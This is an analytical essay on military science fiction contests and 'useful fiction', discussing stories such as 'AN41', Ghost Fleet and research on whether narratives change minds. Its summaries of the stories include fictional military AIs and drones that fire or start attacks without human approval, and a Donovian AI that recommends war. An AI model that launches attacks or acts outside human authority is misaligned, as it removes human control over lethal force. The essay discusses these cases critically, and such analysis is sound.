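Col. Jasper Jeffers, an infantry officer who had recently commanded a brigade, won the 2019 contest with "AN41." His story begins after the war ended in stalemate. Donovia's leaders had attacked because their AI calculated that only violence would improve their position. Jeffers compares this to the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan before the First World War to defeat France quickly. The United States built a more powerful AI, the MIND, but did not want to give it outright control of weapons, so surgeons connect it to the brains of fewer than 200 soldiers, known as Legionnaires, whom the Army selects for their character. As a further safeguard, three living Legionnaires must act together to access the MIND's resources.

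Sgt. Jack Adams, who has no implant, leads a squad that escorts three people with implants into contested territory. Their commander is a major with the callsign AN41. The patrol finds three wrecked houses, a burning station wagon and a frightened boy, who holds up two fingers for his sisters and points uphill. The MIND translates his words and suggests replies. AN41 senses that something is wrong but follows the boy.

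One of the patrol's vehicles explodes. In under three seconds the Americans' four-legged robots open their weapon bays and begin firing missiles and a cannon. Seconds later a railgun destroys AN41's robot. Soon dozens of small missiles are circling overhead, and Jack cannot tell which side launched them. The boy is hit in the leg. AN41 runs to him, hesitates, and falls paralyzed, and the other two Legionnaires also fall. Through Jack's headset, AN41 explains that the enemy wants all three Legionnaires alive and that he has to kill her. He does, and the attack stops immediately. The boy, the only human on the enemy's side, also had an implant, and the enemy's weapons were networked through him.

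Jeffers writes that such fights happen "at a speed humans are not built to manage." The Legion is his solution, but the ambush shows its limits. He never says whether AN41 approves the robots' first shots. If she does not, the robots are autonomous weapons, however closely her brain is connected to the MIND. An implant can bring her information faster without speeding up her judgment, and a moment's hesitation over an injured child brings her down.

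The three-person rule protects against one corrupt Legionnaire, but it also lets an enemy know exactly whom to capture. The last safeguard against that is a sergeant with a rifle. Jeffers adds that the other two Legionnaires had already died. Under the rule, AN41 alone would have been no use to the enemy, so Jack may have killed her for nothing. She thought the others might only be unconscious, and he had about ninety seconds and no way to check. Jeffers does not remark on this, but it is the most convincing part of his case that people cannot keep up.

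AN41 takes the blame for walking into the trap, and no one blames the MIND, which chose the town, watched the sensors and advised her on what to tell the boy. The contest material seldom addresses who is responsible when an AI gives bad advice, and Shabro and Winer did not list the problem among their themes. Their list also omits the friendly weapon that attacks the wrong people through its own error. Jeffers and Hranek both have Donovia's machines make fatal mistakes or ruthless choices, while the American machines fail by missing a threat.

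### What the pooled stories can and cannot show

For a more systematic reading, the computer scientist Peter David (2017) compared 104 relevant stories from the first contest with more than 25,000 Defense Department requests for research from small businesses in *Science Fiction vs. Science Funding*. His software sorted each collection into 100 topics. Each topic was a set of words that tend to occur together, and each word had a weight. He then scored the similarity of all 10,000 pairs of a story topic and a request topic. For each pair, he multiplied the two weights of each word, added up the products, and divided by the overall size of the two sets of weights. Scores ranged from 0 for topics with no words in common to 1 for identical topics.

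The two collections overlapped on the more glamorous technologies, such as drones. The stories mostly left out what David called the "grunt work" of research, including materials, vibration and heat, but offered more on how technologies might interact and affect people. Augmented reality was common in the stories, but the word "augmented" was not among the 50 leading words of any research topic. This may be partly because the requests went back to 1983. The method also counts words and does not measure opinion, so a story in which drones save a platoon and one in which they massacre it could be assigned to the same topic.

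Any count of themes in the 2019 entries has to account for the prompt, which fixed the enemy (Donovia), the place and the date of the invasion. It also listed the technologies in which Donovia had invested, including AI, drones, quantum science, gene editing, nanotechnology and directed energy. Hranek seems to have worked through that list. He includes quantum radar and lasers, and devotes two of his lessons to genetically engineered weapons and microscopic robots, although according to his report nobody could confirm they were there. The 77 stories about war with a near-peer are therefore not evidence that the writers expected one. In the interview about his 2017 entry, Stevenson said he was fairly convinced that wars between equals were a thing of the past. The first contest left the enemy open, so he and Macaulay could write about a smuggling gang in a slum, whereas the 2019 prompt would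 have required him to write about Donovia.

TRADOC's prompt did not mention rules for autonomous weapons, and it described Donovia as investing in technology "like the United States." Jeffers and Hranek each decided that Donovia would trust its machines with more than the Americans would. Two stories are a small number, but the choice suggests an assumption, flattering to the United States, that some American military writers share. The stories are not evidence of how any real rival controls its weapons.

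Even if most entries shared a theme, that would not make it likely to happen. Counting opinions is informative when people form them independently, but these writers had seen many of the same films and read the same news. Hammerquist mentions *Dune*, and Chadwick's soldiers compare clouds of drones to Hitchcock's *The Birds*. If fifty writers take the idea of a swarm from one film, their stories provide about as much evidence as the film alone. The count is also skewed toward dramatic events, because an ambush makes a better story than a quiet patrol or a war that diplomats prevent. Entrants also did not have to estimate how likely their scenarios were. A planner can use the frequency of a theme to learn what people already expect, and perhaps to notice what they have neglected, but would need other evidence to decide which danger to prepare for first.

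## Does fiction help an army prepare?

August Cole and P. W. Singer, the best-known advocates of military fiction, call their method "fictional intelligence" (FICINT) or "useful fiction," meaning stories based on real research and written to inform planners. They also sell it through a company named Useful Fiction. They do not claim that planners can use a story to identify the most likely danger. When they started a monthly fiction column on the defense news site Defense One in February 2026, Singer described the stories as "not predictions, but tools for better thinking" (Defense One, 2026).

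### The case for useful fiction

*Stories From Tomorrow* (2023), a collection from the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), gives the fullest version of the argument in its preface. It argues that a story holds the attention of someone who would give up on a white paper, and that readers understand a new technology better after following a character who has to live with it. It adds that a single scene can show technology, politics and human behavior together, while analysts often treat them separately. People also pass stories on to colleagues, according to the preface, which gives them a common example to argue about.

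In the opening story, a retired Royal Marine named Ellen Tsai tells a historian in 2039 how an enemy with quantum computers broke into British networks. Her squad's drone flew into the squad's own robot. Orders normally went over the network, so an officer had to run from trench to trench telling people to stop using it. Sailors who could still signal with flags saw the trouble and rescued the survivors. The story joins several consequences of losing encryption, so a reader learns them together and will probably remember the flags.

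Readers also learn some incorrect physics. Tsai says that quantum technology let the enemy's data exist in many places at once, so the submarines already had whatever the flying drones had seen. Quantum systems cannot do this, and a submarine would still need an ordinary communications link to receive the data. The historian does not correct her. According to the podcast episode *PW Singer and the Power of Useful Fiction*, Singer has a "no vaporware rule," which requires the technology in such stories to be feasible within a generation. But few readers can tell which details come from research, and a vivid scene can make them remember an error as easily as a fact.

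Dstl's support for the method is not independent of Singer and Cole. P.W. Singer (2026) includes two of the collection's stories in the list of works on his website, and much of the preface's argument also appears on Useful Fiction's website. The company also says research has found that "synthetic experiences" influence the public and policymakers more than academic sources do, but it names no study. The phrase probably comes from a 2017 article by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who argued mainly from theory and from cases such as Tom Clancy's thrillers.

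### How armed forces use stories

The Army has commissioned a novel from Singer and Cole, *Task Force Talon*. Its hero, Maj. Derek Washington, joins a new unit in an allied country and soon has to lead it through drone strikes, cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation aimed at soldiers' families. The Army had announced no release date when Army Times described the project in November 2024. Singer and Cole said in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (September 2025) that they had just completed the novel. It was not on Singer's list of works in June 2026, so the Army had probably not released it by then.

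Singer and Cole wrote the novel *Task Force Talon* to convey the lessons of Field Manual 3-0, the Army's manual on operations, and of recent wars and exercises. Unlike contributors to the Future Warfare Writing Program, who pick a question to explore, they began with the Army's answers. Fiction may suit this purpose, because a young officer may absorb doctrine more readily from a story about a major in trouble than from a manual. But if the novel works, it will show that fiction can teach what the Army already believes, not that it can help the Army find out where it is wrong.

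The Defense One column is more open-ended. *Across the line* (Singer and Cole, 2026) depicts infantry, armor and robots fighting together. An earlier story is about what would happen if the United States led China in hypersonic weapons. This is a useful reversal of Singer and Cole's 2015 novel *Ghost Fleet*, in which China strikes first and the Americans have to recover.

Lt. Col. James Torrence, who commands an Army signal battalion in Belgium, tried a more careful format by following a story with an essay that separated the invented parts from the real ones. In the story, "Maneuver Under a Lying Sky," published on 19 February 2026, Russia disrupts satellite navigation to test NATO's newest allies and newest headquarters. The essay, *When the Fiction Ends*, appeared the next day at the Modern War Institute. The battalion in eastern Finland and the warship off the Swedish island of Gotland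 were fictional, but Finnair had suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, in April 2024 after GPS interference, and a Ryanair flight to Vilnius had diverted to Poland in January 2025.

Torrence then advised units to practice with maps and synchronized watches, learn which radios fail without satellite timing, and report the state of navigation as green, amber or red. He also suggested they ask which part of their current plan would fail first if interference matched that of the past six months over the Baltic. An officer can act on this advice and check the facts behind it. But the advice rests on recorded interference, so Torrence could have given it without the story. The story may have won the essay more readers, or writing it may have helped him notice where units depend on satellites, but it is hard for an outsider to tell whether either happened.

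In *After Action Review*, another writer at the Modern War Institute went further and drew lessons for planners from a fictional operation. The operation, in Cole's story "Underbelly," is led by the British against Russian forces in the Baltics. Reviewing it could give officers practice in analysis, but it could not test the tactics, because Cole had decided how the operation went.

### Bywater, "Ghost Fleet" and the forgotten misses

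Advocates often point to novels that came true. The Army cited Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, when it launched the program, and his is probably the best case. In his 1925 novel *The Great Pacific War*, Japan opens a war in 1931 with a surprise attack, seizes Guam and the Philippines, and then loses as the Americans fight their way back across the Pacific island by island. The plot closely resembles the war of 1941–45, but the opening blow falls on the small American squadron in the Philippines rather than the main fleet at Pearl Harbor. The decisive battle is a gunnery duel between battleships, whereas aircraft carriers dominated the real war.

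Bywater's biographer, William Honan, argued that the novel influenced Adm. Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the Pearl Harbor attack. Yamamoto was a naval attaché in Washington soon after the book appeared and could easily have read it. But he did not need the novel to think of a surprise attack, since Japan had begun its war with Russia in 1904 with one on the fleet at Port Arthur. American officers, too, had been planning for a war with Japan since well before 1925. Bywater and the two navies were considering the same geography, which may be enough to explain their similar ideas.

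Cole and Singer started work on *Ghost Fleet*, a novel about a war with China, in 2012, when much of the American defense establishment was still occupied with insurgents and terrorists. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, an assessment of three novels about war with China, Air Force colonel Jacobsen judged that *Ghost Fleet*'s greatest contribution may have been to popularize the idea that such a war was possible. He was much less impressed by the plot. He called China's occupation of Hawaii outlandish. A vague "Directorate" has replaced the Communist Party, so Cole and Singer can ignore the party's actual aims, and the risk of nuclear war hardly comes up.

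Singer and Cole keep their own list of "Ghost Fleet moments" that have come true. It includes closer military ties between China and Russia, a space-obsessed billionaire involving himself in national security, and the Navy's retirement of its railgun program "too early." A railgun fires projectiles by electromagnetic force, and one turns a key battle in the novel. The Navy's decision to stop developing it seems to count against that forecast. Singer and Cole can count it as a hit only by assuming that the weapon would have worked as well as it does in the book, and with rules this loose the list will keep growing whatever happens.

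All three novels Jacobsen read have trouble ending the war, and each relies on a convenient late intervention by a marvelous weapon or a third country. War on the Rocks' *Plague Stories Are Cold Comfort* raised a similar objection to pandemic fiction: a novel offers an ending to people still in the middle of a crisis. Weak endings are a serious flaw for an army's purposes, because how a war might end ought to affect whether and how to start fighting it. Short stories can avoid the problem by stopping early, as Phillips did by ending before anyone fired, but then they teach nothing about the consequences.

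The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. In *Imagine and Adapt* (2026), a reading list from the Air Force Academy's Institute for Future Conflict, the novelist Matt Gallagher cites H. G. Wells, who wrote about atomic bombs in 1914. But Wells's bombs keep exploding long after they land, and his war leads to a world government. Few people now mention George Chesney's *The Battle of Dorking*, an 1871 story about a German invasion of England, though it started a fashion for such stories.

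Luck alone would produce an impressive list of correct predictions. Suppose a hundred novels each make twenty guesses, and each guess has a one in twenty chance of coming true. About a hundred of the two thousand guesses will come true. To test fiction's record fairly, a researcher would need to collect every future-war story from a given period, write down the stories' claims before checking any of them, and count the misses as well as the hits.

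Even an accurate novel helps an army only if someone acts on it. Many commanders told their subordinates to read *Ghost Fleet*, according to Jacobsen, and the Marine Corps held workshops around it. Singer and Cole say that useful fiction has helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would not otherwise have won approval, and the company's website credits the novel with influencing procurement and doctrine. Neither claim comes with an example that an outsider could check. The website also wrongly says that the US Army, rather than Dstl, commissioned *Stories from Tomorrow*, so the company's account of its record deserves some caution. The novel's clearest effect on the Army may be that it led to the Future Warfare Writing Program.

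Fiction's influence on defense policy can be traced. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether that could happen. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan followed the resulting staff work through to a 1984 presidential directive on computer security. Dstl's preface mentions another case, in which British fears of a German "death ray" led to radar. Government scientists calculated that the ray was impractical but that radio waves could detect aircraft. In both cases a fanciful idea prompted a question, and the benefit came from the experts who answered it.

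### Vividness and probability

A good story may also make its events seem more likely than they are. In a classic demonstration published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

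These answers cannot both be right. Every suspension happens either with an invasion or without one, so:

P(suspension) = P(suspension and invasion) + P(suspension without invasion)

The combination can't be likelier than the suspension by itself, because the probability of a suspension without an invasion can't be below zero. With the analysts' numbers, it would be 0.14 − 0.47 = −0.33 percent. No individual contradicted himself, since each group saw only one version. But the invasion gave people a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

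Fiction writers constantly give reasons for events, and each detail they add makes the story more convincing but its exact plot less probable. Hranek's war between the United States and Donovia depends on five steps: the surveillance software misses the invasion, jamming cuts off the underwater drones, the drones conclude that their ships have sunk, one of them attacks, and its torpedo hits a carrier. If each step had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the probability of the whole sequence would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

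Singer would reply that the stories are not forecasts. That is a fair defense of writing them, since Hranek's plot can expose a dangerous rule for drones even if the plot is very unlikely. But telling readers this may not stop the details from misleading them. The analysts in Istanbul worked in forecasting and planning, and many had used scenarios before, yet the extra detail still misled them. There is little reason to think a disclaimer on the first page would have helped.

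Advocates can also recommend reading several stories together, so that no single future dominates readers' thinking. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a test of something similar in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, then break them into more specific scenarios and judge how likely each was. As the experts imagined more ways for things to happen, they gave higher probabilities, until those for mutually exclusive futures totaled more than 100 percent. The effect was stronger among the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, than among hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea.

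So reading more stories may lead an open-minded officer to overestimate how likely each one is. Tetlock, however, used short analytical sketches and measured probability judgments rather than preparedness. An officer who overestimates the chance of jamming may still be better prepared for it than one who has never thought about it. Overestimation becomes a problem when a commander has to divide limited training time among dangers that all seem likely. A simple precaution would be to have readers assign probabilities that add up to 100 percent after discussing a set of stories.

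### Whether stories change minds

The company's claim that stories influence people more than academic sources do is partly testable. The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?* summarizes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard. It covered 37 studies of beliefs with 7,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a narrative and a change in belief, so narratives accounted for roughly 3 percent of the variation (0.17 squared). The effect was statistically significant for true stories but not for fictional ones. This offers little support for the idea that fiction is unusually powerful, though it does not prove that fiction has no effect.

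Experiments comparing stories with factual evidence come mostly from other fields, especially health. Simon Zebregs and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2015 and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes, while stories did more to change what people intended to do. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Traci Freling and colleagues found that statistics were generally more persuasive, except on emotionally engaging subjects such as severe threats, which would include war. These results suggest that a story might be better at getting a commander to schedule training without satellite navigation, and a briefing better at explaining how common interference with the signal is. That would be a reason to pair a story with an essay, as Torrence did.

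Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to the program's subject in a 2018 survey experiment on science fiction and "killer robots." They asked Americans which films they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, reminding some of them of science fiction before asking for their opinions. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder mattered mainly for these heavy viewers and had no clear effect on the public as a whole. The films may not have caused the opposition, since people who already worry about armed robots may choose to watch them. Soldiers who write and read military science fiction may resemble the heavy viewers more than the general public, but Young and Carpenter measured whether people approved of a weapon, not whether they could anticipate how it might fail.

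The Army most needs an experiment with officers as subjects. Instructors could randomly give half of a class a story about losing the network and the other half a briefing of the same length with the same facts. Some weeks later, both groups would look for weaknesses in an unfamiliar plan, and judges who did not know which students had read the story would score the answers. The instructors could also ask the students how likely various events were, to see whether the story had distorted their sense of risk. Neither Dstl nor Useful Fiction mentions such a comparison when making the case for stories, though someone may have run one. The Future Warfare Writing Program itself also appears to have no public evaluation, although the Army may have done one internally. It is reasonable to hope that the program produces more flexible thinkers, as it claims, but no public evidence appears to confirm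 this.

### Who chooses the futures

An army may also prefer stories that suit it. Maj. Dan Maurer raises a version of this objection in *The Future Fallacy* (2015), a fictional dialogue in a bar between an aide to the country's top general and a Senate staff member. The staff member argues that when a senior officer describes the future of war, he usually wants either to escape a policy he dislikes or to defend the way things are. An officer worried about cuts to the Army, for instance, can predict a return to tank battles. The aide replies that preparing for the worst is part of an officer's job. She has a point, but Congress would find it hard to tell whether an officer is doing that or pursuing one of the aims the staff member describes.

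Motive matters less for a captain writing a short story than for a general seeking a budget. But the Danish literary scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen (2026) sees another problem in how strikingly alike the futures in this kind of fiction are. His *Redskab i sikkerhedens tjeneste* describes a workshop that Singer and Cole held in Tampa, Florida, in 2022 to teach 40 soldiers to turn threat scenarios into short stories. The best were to join Singer and Cole's own in an anthology for American special operations forces. If Engberg-Pedersen is right, the stories could be alike without any censorship, simply because the same teachers supplied the method and the sponsor supplied the threats.

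The program handles this better than commissioned projects do because its contributors choose their own subjects and speak for themselves, whereas *Task Force Talon* starts from an Army manual. But an open call only widens the range of submissions, and editors still decide which ones to publish. The Army put most of the 2017 contest entries online, so outsiders could read many that didn't win. If the program's editors did the same with the stories they turned down, readers could judge whether those stories were rejected for bad writing or because the futures they described were unwelcome.
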